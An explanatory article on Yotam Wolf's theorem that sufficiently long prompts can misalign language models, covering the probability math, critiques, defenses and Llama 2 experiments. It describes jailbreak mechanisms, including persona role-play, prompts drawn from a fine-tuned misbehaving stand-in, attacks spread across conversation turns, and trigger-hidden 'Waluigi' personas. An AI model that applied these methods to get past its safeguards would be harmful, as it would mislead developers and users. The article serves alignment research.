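# Yotam Wolf and the theory of the limits of language model alignment

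## Wolf's research path, collaborators and papers

Yotam Wolf is a machine learning researcher who has published from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on the mathematics of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wolf's best-known result is a theorem about alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers want. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Levine and colleagues (2023) proved that, under stated assumptions, a long enough prompt can make an aligned model return to behavior that training had made rare. Wolf is also first author of two later papers. One analyzes the drawbacks of a different way of controlling a model, and the other examines why models do worse on several coding tasks together than on each task alone.

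### Collaborators

All three papers list Wolf's affiliation as the Hebrew University and Amnon Shashua as the last author. Shashua holds the Sachs chair in computer science there and co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 1999, according to Hebrew University's *Amnon Shashua Brief Bio*. In August 2023 he founded AA-I Technologies, an AI company in Jerusalem, as Globes reported in *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI*.

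Noam Wies, also at the Hebrew University, shares equal credit with Wolf for the alignment paper. Its proof adapts a method from *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 paper by Wies, Yoav Levine and Shashua about a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The alignment paper relaxes one of the method's assumptions and applies it to good and bad behavior. Levine was at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models, when the alignment paper came out; the steering paper lists Levine at the Hebrew University.

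Oshri Avnery also co-wrote the alignment paper, and Dorin Shteyman and Binyamin Rothberg co-wrote both later papers. Yotam Wolf is a different person from Lior Wolf, a Tel Aviv University professor whose home page mentions a doctorate with Shashua.

### The papers, 2023 to 2025

Wolf, Wies, Levine and Shashua released the alignment paper as a preprint in April 2023. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main peer-reviewed venues, published a version in July 2024 that also lists Avnery as an author. The central claim is more careful in the published version. The preprint's abstract states the result for any behavior that a model has some chance of showing. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) preface the same claim with "within the limits of this framework". Their new abstract also drops a separate finding about personas, the characters that a prompt can tell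 a model to play. The Hebrew University's record of the conference paper lists Wolf and Wies as corresponding authors. The European Research Council and the Israel Science Foundation supported the work.

A second paper was already out by the time of the conference. The theorem covers only frozen models, whose weights and internal representations stay unchanged in use. Wolf and colleagues end the alignment paper by recommending methods that act on a model while it runs. One such method is steering, which adds chosen vectors to the model's internal representations. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) ask how much usefulness a model loses as steering improves its behavior. They posted the first version in January 2024, under a title without the last three words, and presented the paper in 2025 at FM-Wild,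 a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

The third paper turns from alignment to programming problems. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg, Shteyman and Shashua (2024) compare a model that solves several problems within one context with separate copies that solve one problem each. They posted the paper in September 2024 and revised it in January 2025; Wies and Levine did not co-author it. Like the steering paper, it treats interference with a model's last layer as random noise in the scores that decide its next word, and calculates how much damage the noise does.

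No newer work by Wolf has turned up. In July 2026, ML Anthology's author page for *Wolf, Yotam* listed only the ICML paper and the ICLR workshop paper. In September 2025, a bibliography page titled *Yotam Wolf* had four records, including two versions of the alignment paper but no doctoral thesis.

Public sources do not give Wolf's degree, supervisor or present role. Hebrew University's *Alumni Search* lists several doctoral graduates named Wolf but none named Yotam. The newest degrees listed around that name date from 2023, so Wolf may have received one later. Wolf's last dated affiliation is the Hebrew University, on a copy of the steering paper from 27 May 2025. There are no known interviews with Wolf or opinion pieces by Wolf. The only evidence of Wolf's views is the joint papers, which do not show which author held which opinion, or how strongly.

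### Language models as probability distributions

Wolf's arguments all start by describing a language model as a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text "to produce a distribution over text", as Noam Razin of Princeton puts it in *Understanding and Overcoming Failures of Language Model Finetuning*. Such a distribution gives every possible string a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Each reply is one draw from the distribution, so one polite answer proves little about the model, and a theorem about the model's behavior has to cover the whole distribution.

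In practice the model works through a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For three tokens,

P(t₁ t₂ t₃) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂),

where the upright bar means "given". Multiplication makes length matter a great deal. If each token of a 200-token program has a 99% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were right, the whole program has a chance of only about 13%.

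The probability of each token comes from a score, its logit. At the last layer the network has turned the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation. Multiplying that list by a fixed matrix gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

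P(token i | text so far) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The powers of e are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come to 67%, 24% and 9%.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by e. A change to the hidden representation adds to the logits, so it multiplies the odds between tokens. Most of the mathematics in the steering and coding papers follows from this.

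Softmax also never gives a probability of exactly zero when the logits are finite, so training can make a sentence extremely unlikely but not impossible. (Software can refuse to draw the least likely tokens, but that rule is added outside the network.) A nonzero probability does not by itself guarantee that some prompt can elicit the sentence, so Wolf's theorem needs further assumptions about how the unwanted text is structured within the distribution.

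### Prompting as conditioning

A prompt changes nothing inside the network. It fixes the opening of the text, and the model supplies a continuation. In the language of probability this is conditioning:

P(reply | prompt) = P(prompt followed by reply) / P(prompt).

Conditioning can make rare text much more likely. In a toy distribution of 1,000 equally likely texts, 990 are polite and 10 are rude, so a text drawn at random has a 1% chance of being rude. If five of the rude texts and five of the polite ones open with "Listen here", half of the texts with that opening are rude. Conditioning on that opening therefore raises the chance of rudeness from 1% to 50% without changing the underlying distribution.

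The effect depends on how much more common the opening is among rude texts than among polite ones. If it were equally common in both, the share would stay at 1%, however long the opening was. The same reasoning applies to conversations, where the model conditions on everything said so far, including its own earlier replies, so a refusal in the first turn affects what is likely in the second.

### Alignment, RLHF and jailbreaks

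Developers train language models on text that contains falsehoods, insults and bad advice, and a model that has learned the distribution of such text can produce all of them. Wolf and co-authors use "alignment" to mean removing such behavior. In AI safety, the word often has a wider meaning that includes whether an AI system's goals match what people want. Wolf's theorem is about the text a model produces and does not deal with hidden goals.

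Developers can also use conditioning to align a model, by placing a fixed text, called an aligning prompt, before whatever the user types. Wolf and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and co-authors, who found that a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made a model's output less toxic.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's weights. People judge which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on those preferences and tune the language model to produce answers with a high reward. Razin summarizes this procedure in *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions better and did better on toxicity tests. The tuned model has a new distribution of answers, in which the ones people dislike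 are rarer. The alignment paper examines whether making those answers rarer is enough.

Jailbreaks are the practical reason to doubt it. These prompts get an aligned model to produce what its developers trained it to avoid. When the paper appeared, a popular kind told the chatbot to play a character with no scruples, and the model answered in character. Other attacks don't resemble ordinary requests. Eric Wallace and co-authors had shown in 2019 that short strings of adversarial text could trigger offensive output.

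This evidence concerned particular models and prompts. A developer could reply that the next round of training would fix the problem, and for any single prompt that might well be true. Wolf and co-authors wanted a result about every model that meets certain conditions, however it was trained. Whether the result applies to real models therefore depends on whether they meet those conditions.

### KL divergence

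In the toy case, the opening "Listen here" worked because it was so much commoner in rude texts than in polite ones. To turn this into a theorem, Wolf and co-authors need a number for how strongly text from one source gives away that it did not come from another. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. In words: draw outcomes from P, note each time how much likelier the outcome was under P than under Q, take the logarithm, and average.

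Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Each toss of the fair coin is equally likely to give heads, which is mild evidence for Q, or tails, which is strong evidence for P. With natural logarithms, the evidence averages about 0.51 per toss in favor of P, or 5.1 over ten tosses. For someone who began with no idea which coin it was, a log ratio of 5.1 means odds of about 165 to 1 that the coin is fair. Because adding logarithms multiplies the odds, even a very strong initial belief in the wrong coin gives way after a moderate number of tosses.

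KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the tosses come from the biased coin, the average evidence against the fair one is about 0.37 per toss. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when P can produce something that Q cannot. Developers also use it in RLHF, usually as a penalty that keeps the tuned model from drifting too far from the original.

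The alignment paper replaces the coin tosses with sentences and the two coins with two parts of one model, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The prompt is a series of sentences typical of the ill-behaved part.

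## How a prompt can undo alignment: the main theorem and its assumptions

Wolf and co-authors call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB). It expresses bad behavior as a number and bounds how far a prompt can lower that number.

### Scoring behavior

The framework begins with a function B that scores any text from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behavior, such as politeness. Helpfulness has its own function, and the same text can score well on one and badly on the other. In an example from Wolf and colleagues, an insult followed by advice to see a doctor is helpful but rude, while courteously suggesting that a smoker give up on quitting is polite but unhelpful.

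The behavior expectation is the average score of the text a model produces:

B_P = E[B(s)], with s drawn from P.

If 98% of a model's sentences score +1 and the other 2% score −1, its behavior expectation is 0.96. B_P(x) denotes the same average after a prompt x, taken over the conditional distribution P(· | x). Wolf and co-authors sample one sentence at a time, so their results apply to the next sentence after a prompt, not to a whole essay. They expect a version for paragraphs to work too, with different numbers.

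Wolf and his coauthors define misalignment relative to a bad score γ, where −1 ≤ γ < 0. A model is "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for any ε > 0, some prompt brings its behavior expectation below γ + ε.

### A well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part

Training text comes from many sources, some civil and some toxic. Wolf and colleagues treat the model's distribution as a weighted sum, with one distribution for each source. They then group the ill-behaved sources together and the rest together, which gives a mixture of two components:

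P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and the prior weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. In this framework, a well-aligned model has a very small α.

The equation applies to whole texts, as if one component were picked at random before the first word. With probability α the entire text comes from P₋, and otherwise it all comes from P₊. The opening sentences are therefore evidence about which component is generating the text.

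Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the equation alone is a weak assumption. The theorem also assumes that P₋ stays bad, meaning that its behavior expectation is at most γ after every possible prompt, even one containing ten polite exchanges.

The components must also stay distinguishable. When both are prompted with the same n sentences drawn from P₋, the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ for the next sentence must exceed β on average, for every n. This condition excludes a well-behaved component that picks up the tone of a long abusive prompt, because its sentences would come to resemble those of P₋ and the divergence would shrink toward zero. In an appendix, Wolf and co-authors relax the condition to let the divergence shrink somewhat, which can change how the required prompt length depends on α.

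### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 covers any model that meets these conditions with α above 0. For every ε above 0, some prompt brings the model's behavior expectation below γ + ε, and the length of that prompt in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The logarithms are natural. Because the bound depends on α only through its logarithm, making bad behavior rarer adds little to it. With β = 5, making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the bound. Doubling β halves the bound. A model with a smaller α than another can therefore have a shorter misaligning prompt if its ill-behaved component is more distinguishable. Wolf and co-authors conjecture that RLHF lowers α and raises β.

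### Evidence, sentence by sentence

The proof rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating odds in the light of evidence. After a prompt x,

odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(x)/P₊(x).

When the sentences in x are typical of P₋, each adds at least β on average to the logarithm of the last ratio, so it multiplies the odds by about e^β, or about 148 when β = 5. The table starts from α = 10⁻⁶ and, for simplicity, uses a P₋ that always scores −1 and a P₊ that always scores +1.

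| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of P₋ | Weight of P₋ | Behavior expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 1 to 6,700 | 0.00015 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1 to 45 | 0.02 | +0.96 |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.77 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 485 to 1 | 0.998 | −0.996 |

For ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or 3.5 sentences, so four are enough. The change is abrupt, so a tester who stopped after two sentences would see a model that still behaved well about 98% of the time.

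Real sentences carry more or less evidence than the average, so the proof uses an average over all prompts of n sentences drawn from P₋. The average log ratio exceeds nβ, so at least one of those prompts must have a log ratio above nβ. For that prompt, P₊(x)/P₋(x) is below e^(−nβ).

Wolf and co-authors then bound the gap between the prompted model and its ill-behaved component:

|B_P(x) − B_P₋(x)| ≤ 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(x)/P₋(x).

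If P₊(x)/P₋(x) is at most αε/4, the gap is smaller than ε. Solving for n gives the length in the theorem. The bound is slightly looser than necessary, since log 2 could replace log 4. P₋ scores at most γ, so the whole model scores below γ + ε.

The main theorem establishes that a misaligning prompt exists, but not that such prompts are common. A further theorem in an appendix covers prompts drawn at random from P₋. It also assumes that the evidence has a variance below σ² per sentence. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, a random prompt must be longer than both (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ). With the values above and σ = 2.5, a random prompt of more than ten sentences has at least a 90% chance of success.

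An attacker cannot draw sentences from P₋, because nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model. But the prompt can come from any source, as long as it is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor much larger than 1/α. An attacker can therefore use a stand-in for P₋, such as a second model trained to behave badly.

### The theory of in-context learning

The same updating can let a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, explained this by treating the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks, so that each example is evidence about which task the prompt poses. They proved that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and confidence increase.

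Wies and colleagues argue that the examples in a prompt mostly identify a task the model has already learned. They point to experiments by Min and co-authors, who found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance.

The alignment paper replaces the task with the ill-behaved component and the examples with the misaligning prompt. The earlier proof assumed that, within each task, successive passages separated by a marker such as a line break are nearly independent. That assumption suits a list of separate examples better than a prompt whose sentences build on one another. Wolf and co-authors relax it by measuring the evidence in each sentence given all the earlier ones. If both proofs describe real models, the sensitivity to context that makes examples useful also makes misaligning prompts work, so a developer who trained it away to stop those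 prompts would risk losing the benefit of examples too.

Other researchers study this Bayesian picture in small, controlled settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained networks with two idealized Bayesian predictors on problems such as linear regression. One predictor is based only on the tasks in the training mixture, and the other on the wider distribution those tasks came from. The researchers in such experiments build the mixture themselves, so they know its components. Nobody has a list of components for a large language model, which may not have fixed components at all.

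### The objection on LessWrong

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, began a thread about the paper on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety researchers. Shah thought that the claim in the preprint's abstract could not be true in every case, and tried to refute the theorem with a toy model whose only outputs are A, B and C. The model produces A 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. The other 20% of the time, it produces C without a prompt and B with one. C scores −1, while A and B score +1.

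Shah split this model into two components, one that always produces A and one that produces the rest. Their outputs never overlap, so the components are perfectly distinguishable. Yet no prompt can make C more likely, because C appears only when there is no prompt.

Another commenter found the flaw. The ill-behaved component must score at most γ after every prompt, but here it produces the harmless B after any prompt. Shah had thought the condition required only one bad case, and accepted the correction. The toy model also violates the mixture equation. In a mixture of these two components, a text that opens with C must come from the ill-behaved one, so A could never follow, yet in the toy model A follows C 80% of the time.

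Shah still found the theorem uninformative, seeing little in it beyond the point that if a model can always misbehave and a prompt can always supply evidence for misbehavior, then enough evidence will make misbehavior likely.

Johannes Treutlein, another contributor to the thread, argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. Treutlein imagined a model that ignores its prompt, so that each sentence it produces is bad with probability α and good otherwise. Bad behavior is always possible, and bad sentences can be easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt of any length changes the probability of a bad sentence.

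The theorem does not cover this model, because the model's distribution over whole texts contains no component that stays bad. If α is 1%, the chance of two bad sentences in a row is 0.01%, and the chance of three is 0.0001%. A component that produced only bad sentences could not have a weight larger than the chance of a bad run of any length. That chance approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the component's weight would have to be zero.

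Real models do respond to their prompts, so Treutlein's milder cases are more relevant. A model might ignore some sentences in the prompt, or switch characters partway through a text. Suppose an ill-behaved character has a 30% chance of switching to a well-behaved one after each sentence, and the well-behaved one never switches back. Even if the last sentence certainly came from the ill-behaved character, the next has only a 70% chance of coming from it. The theorem's guarantee then fails, but a prompt that makes bad behavior 70% likely is still a successful attack. The proof may therefore not apply to real models, but those models could still be unsafe.

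### The case for the mixture

In their appendix on limitations, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture on the grounds that a model learns the statistics of its training data, which come from different sources, so one can always write the model as a sum over sources. They also stress that the sum is over whole texts, so the weights depend on the prompt. In Treutlein's example, a component of the mixture is drawn at random again for each sentence, so the weights stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues argue that their version captures the strong dependence on context observed in language models.

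This makes some kind of mixture plausible, but the theorem requires more. P₋ must score below 0 on average after every prompt, but a toxic forum also contains civil posts, and the sentence after a civil opening may well be civil too. A trained network also only approximates its data. It is safer to call the sum over sources "assumed", as Wolf and colleagues do in their conference slides.

One of these assumptions is stricter than necessary, because the proof uses the bad score of P₋ only once, after the misaligning prompt. This weaker condition is easier to meet, since a toxic source is much more likely to stay toxic after several abusive sentences than after a polite conversation. Wolf and co-authors found that good and bad statements form separate clusters in the internal representations of LLaMA models. This suggests that the models distinguish the two, but a model that switches between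 characters could have the same clusters.

### How the claim changed

Treutlein's example contradicts the April 2023 abstract as worded, because the imagined model has a nonzero chance of bad behavior and no prompt can raise that chance. Wolf and colleagues avoid this problem in the published abstract by limiting the claim to their framework. The published paper does not cite the LessWrong thread, and there is no evidence that the criticism caused the change.

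In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues also stated the theorem informally, claiming that there is a prompt that produces negative behavior with probability 1. Theorem 1 guarantees only a prompt that brings the average score close to γ or lower. If γ is −0.2 and every sentence scores either −1 or +1, the model could still behave well 40% of the time. The published version omits the informal statement.

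The published version also weakened a mathematical assumption. The preprint required the two components to remain distinguishable after any prompt, while the published definition averages over text drawn from P₋, which makes the theorem stronger. Wolf and co-authors replaced their rough scaling estimate for the prompt length with the explicit formula. The conclusion of the 2024 slides still makes the sweeping claim that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt", without mentioning the framework's limits there.

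### The Waluigi effect

Despite the objection, Treutlein thought the paper had some merit. If a model does infer which character is speaking, the theorem applies, and it makes precise an argument people were already having about the "Waluigi effect". This is the idea that training a model to play a well-behaved character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. Cleo Nardo described it in a 2023 LessWrong post that Wolf and co-authors cite, and it is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

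The argument depends on lopsided evidence. Suppose Luigi always says A, while Waluigi says A or B with equal probability. Starting from even odds, ten A's in a row reduce the probability of Waluigi to 1 in 1,025, but a single B then rules out Luigi.

BEB covers the updating but not the pretense. The theorem requires the bad component, P₋, to score below 0 after every prompt, and a Waluigi who acts politely until some trigger appears does not meet that condition.

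In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues considered a mixture of many personas and found that the prompt length needed to bring out a persona of weight w grows in proportion to log(1/w)/β. A rare but distinctive character can therefore require a shorter prompt than a common but vague tendency. Ignoring the other terms, a persona with weight 10⁻⁹ and β = 10 takes about two sentences, while a tendency with weight 10⁻³ and β = 1 takes about seven. They offered this as an explanation of role-play jailbreaks.

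The later paper *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a composition of several hidden tendencies. It proves that, within this framework, bringing out the unwanted character and then suppressing it works better than suppressing it directly, which suggests training models in those two steps.

### Does the mixture survive RLHF?

The argument from training sources best fits a model that has had only its initial training. But Wolf and colleagues intend their framework mainly for models tuned with methods such as RLHF, because untuned models are easy to prompt into bad behavior.

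In an idealized form of RLHF, the mixture survives. Suppose the developer rewards whole texts and applies the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The best possible tuned model is then

P′(s) = P(s) × e^(r(s)/λ) / Z,

where r(s) is the reward for text s, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ in place of P gives another mixture with a different prior weight. If α was 1% and every ill-behaved text earns 10λ less reward than every well-behaved one, the new weight is about 5 in 10 million. That is tiny but above zero, so Theorem 1 would still apply if the tuned components met its other conditions.

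In practice, developers reward only the model's reply to a given prompt. They can put abusive prompts into the training set and reward refusals, which can make refusal the usual response even if the original model had only a 1% chance of refusing. The tuned model would then no longer update on abuse as a whole-text mixture does, and it might have no component that stays bad after every prompt. We can't tell how far real tuning goes in this direction from the origin of the training data, so we need experiments on tuned models.

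## Aligning prompts, conversations and the tests on Llama 2

Theorem 1 concerns a bare model and a single prompt, but chatbots usually have more protection. The developer places instructions before the user's text, the model's earlier refusals stay in the conversation, and software can generate several answers and show only the best. For each of these defenses, Wolf and colleagues prove that a misaligning prompt still exists and give a length sufficient for it to work.

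### Aligning prompts

An aligning prompt supplies evidence for the well-behaved component, P₊, before the attacker writes anything. To limit how much the attacker has to outweigh, Wolf and colleagues introduce β′, an upper bound on the average evidence for P₊ in each sentence drawn from P₊. Theorem 2 covers an aligning prompt of m such sentences. With probability at least 1 − δ, a misaligning prompt exists with length

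(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1.

The published theorem has δ in place of ε in the second logarithm, but the proof uses ε. The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The second term grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt, because each aligning sentence adds at most β′ on average and each of the attacker's sentences removes at least β. The square root allows for an aligning prompt that happens to carry more evidence than average.

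With β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence aligning prompt adds about 20 sentences to the bound, and a twenty-sentence one adds about 36.

Theorem 2 also has stricter assumptions than Theorem 1. The two components must stay distinguishable after any opening text that ends with a badly behaved sentence. The attacker supplies that sentence, which adds the 1 at the end of the formula. The evidence must have limited variance, whatever text came before. Every badly behaved sentence must also be more likely under P₋ than under P₊. The proof uses this last condition only for the attacker's first sentence, so a few exceptions would not affect the result because the attacker could choose another sentence.

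Developers usually write real aligning prompts as instructions, while the theorem assumes text drawn at random from P₊. An instruction could provide more evidence than a typical sentence, which would make the bound too low. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that safety instructions placed before the conversation on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

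### The model's own replies

In a conversation, the model's good replies have the same effect as an aligning prompt, because each refusal makes the next one more likely. Theorem 3 gives the total amount of text the user needs. If the model has given n replies of k sentences each, the addition to the bound from Theorem 1 is

n × [(β′/β)k + (σ/β)√(nk/δ) + 1].

The limit β′ must now hold after any text that ends with a badly behaved sentence, because the model is replying to an attacker. With the same values as before, five replies of three sentences each add about 49 sentences. Nearly half of these come from the square root, which grows with the number of replies because the guarantee must hold for all of them at once.

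The user can spread this text over the conversation. Here each message needs at most about ten sentences plus a fifth of the length from Theorem 1. Limiting the length of each message therefore gives little protection if the user can keep sending messages.

The bound treats every reply as evidence for P₊, which is the worst case for the attacker. Once P₋ has most of the weight, the model's replies are more likely to come from P₋, which helps the attacker. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues also proved that a misaligned model does not recover quickly. Its behavior expectation stays below γ/2 until the rest of the conversation reaches a length proportional to that of the misaligning prompt.

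### Choosing the best of n answers

Theorem 4 covers software that draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues assume a perfect judge, so one good answer among the n is enough. Even so, this defense adds only (log n)/β sentences to the bound. For β = 5, that is 0.92 sentences when n = 100 and 1.8 when n = 10,000.

A bad answer gets through only if all n answers come from P₋. If P₋ has weight w after the prompt, the chance of this is wⁿ. In the earlier example with β = 5 and α = 10⁻⁶, a three-sentence prompt gave P₋ a weight of 0.77. Drawing 100 answers cuts the chance of a bad one from 77% to practically zero. But with the same 100 answers, a fourth sentence in the prompt raises w to 0.998 and the chance to 81%, and a fifth raises the chance to 99.9%.

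Best-of-n does much better when judged by average reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest average reward a model can reach for a given KL divergence from the original model, and best-of-n came close to that optimum on safety and summarization data. The two results are compatible, because a method can be nearly optimal on average and still fail on a prompt that an attacker has chosen.

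### Guaranteed lengths are upper bounds

All these formulas give lengths at which a misaligning prompt certainly exists. They do not rule out shorter ones, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. A defense that adds 20 sentences to the bound might therefore lengthen the prompt a real attacker needs by much less.

This weakens the paper's suggestion that limits on prompt length could serve as a guardrail. If the limit is below the bound, the theorem no longer guarantees that a prompt can misalign the model, but a short prompt might still do so. Showing that short prompts are safe would require a minimum length for prompts that misalign the model. The preprint's assumption that no sentence could shift the log odds between the components by more than a constant c provides such a minimum, because a prompt would then need about (log 1/α)/c sentences to bring P₋ to even odds. The published version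 limits only the averages and variances of these shifts, so a rare sentence could shift the log odds far more.

### The tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta trained with RLHF. They tested two behaviors, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, using statements from a collection that Ethan Perez and co-authors published in 2022.

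Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Each test prompt was a series of sentences drawn from such a stand-in.

The first experiment estimated the constants in the theorems, using the unmodified chat model in place of P₊. For agreeableness, the KL divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 as the prompt grew, which gave β ≈ 20 and β′ ≈ 30. The variance σ² was about 50. For anti-immigration views, β was about half as large. Each measurement covered only the first eight tokens of a reply.

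The estimate of β′ is less reliable than that of β. Theorem 2 depends on the evidence in text drawn from P₊, but the experiment measured the evidence in text drawn from the stand-in for P₋. The divergence in the other direction, and so the true β′, could be quite different. The estimate of σ² has the same problem.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the first extra assumption of Theorem 2. After a neutral opening, the two models were harder to tell apart, but one sentence of bad behavior brought the divergence back to about 20. This supports the assumption for the openings they tried, but the theorem requires it to hold for every opening.

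The second experiment tested the predicted length of the prompt needed to change the model's behavior. In a true mixture with very different components, the KL divergence of P₋ from the whole model starts near log(1/α) and falls by about β with each sentence of the prompt. It approaches zero after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences, when the behavior should also change. A line fitted to the first three sentences gives an estimate of about three sentences for this length.

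To check this, Wolf and colleagues drew 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand as good or bad. The chat model's behavior turned bad at about the predicted length. An aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Theorem 2 allows a longer delay. With the estimates from the first experiment and δ = 0.1, even a one-sentence aligning prompt raises the bound by 3.6 sentences. The observed delay is consistent with an upper bound, but it does not show whether the delay grows in proportion to the aligning prompt's length.

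### What a stand-in can show

In the experiments, text from an imperfect substitute for P₋ misaligned the model within a few sentences. This counters the objection that the theorem's misaligning prompts might exist but be impossible to find.

The tests on Llama 2 do not establish that the chat model contains an ill-behaved component, because a model with no fixed components could also come to resemble the stand-in by continuing text in the style of its prompt. The fitted α also relies on the stand-in being a real component. If it is not, the divergence before any prompt measures only how much the stand-in differs from the chat model.

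The two experiments also used differently trained stand-ins for P₋. In the first, the chat model resisted the prompts and stayed distinct from the stand-in, as P₊ should. In the second, it converged to the stand-in, as the whole mixture should. Neither experiment tests whether a single P₋ can stay distinct from P₊ while the whole model converges to it, as the theory requires.

### Does RLHF make attacks easier?

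The preprint's introduction lists a result under the heading "RLHF can make things worse". Wolf and colleagues proved that a larger β shortens the bound, but they labeled the claim that RLHF raises β a conjecture. They reasoned that tuning teaches a model to separate good sentences from bad ones more sharply, so each bad sentence gives stronger evidence about which component is producing the text.

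The published version drops the heading and leaves the conjecture open, but adds some evidence. Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on Llama 2 13B, the pretrained model without RLHF. They estimated β at between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the value from the same kind of fit on the chat model. The comparison is imperfect because the stand-in for the pretrained model was also trained differently.

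If RLHF increased β fivefold, it would have to reduce α from 1% to 1 in 10 billion to keep log(1/α)/β the same. It may well do that, since the paper's estimates of log(1/α) run from 18 to 30, which correspond to an α of about 1 in 66 million to 1 in 10 trillion. In these tests the chat model was still harder to misalign at first. After one sentence all its replies were good, while the pretrained model was already producing bad ones. The evidence therefore fits the conjecture that RLHF raises β, but does not suggest that RLHF made Llama 2 less safe overall.

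### Newer models

Long conversations still weaken the safeguards of some newer models but have much less effect on others. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) recorded a steep fall in safe replies from three open-weight models. In tests for *BLINDSPOT* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 abandoned at most a tenth of their refusals.

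*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested the Bayesian mechanism more closely, using statements from the same Perez collection on models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. As the number of examples of a persona in the context grew, the models' answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then leveled off, following the S-shaped curve that a two-component mixture predicts. A fitted Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's answer probabilities on held-out data.

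However, doubling the number of examples less than doubled the evidence, so it grew more slowly than Theorem 1 assumes. The relaxed condition in the alignment paper's appendix allows for this by letting the divergence after n sentences shrink as fast as β/n^η, where η is below 1. The total evidence is then at least βn^(1−η), which still grows without limit. If η = 1/2, the required length is the square of the length in Theorem 1, so three sentences become nine and ten become a hundred. In such a model, making bad behavior rarer gives much more protection than the original formula suggests.

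### Filters outside the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use a separate program to block dangerous prompts or answers. The theorems of Wolf and colleagues do not cover such filters, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that filters also have limits.

Their first theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model. It shows that for some models and harmful prompts, no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that the filter must let through a wide variety of innocent prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve a puzzle hidden in the prompt, but the filter does not.

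A second theorem extends this to filters that read the answer, even ones that run for longer than the model. It assumes that the harm itself is hard to judge, as with a business plan whose effects appear only years later. A third theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, and depends on watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's text) that survive the filter's edits.

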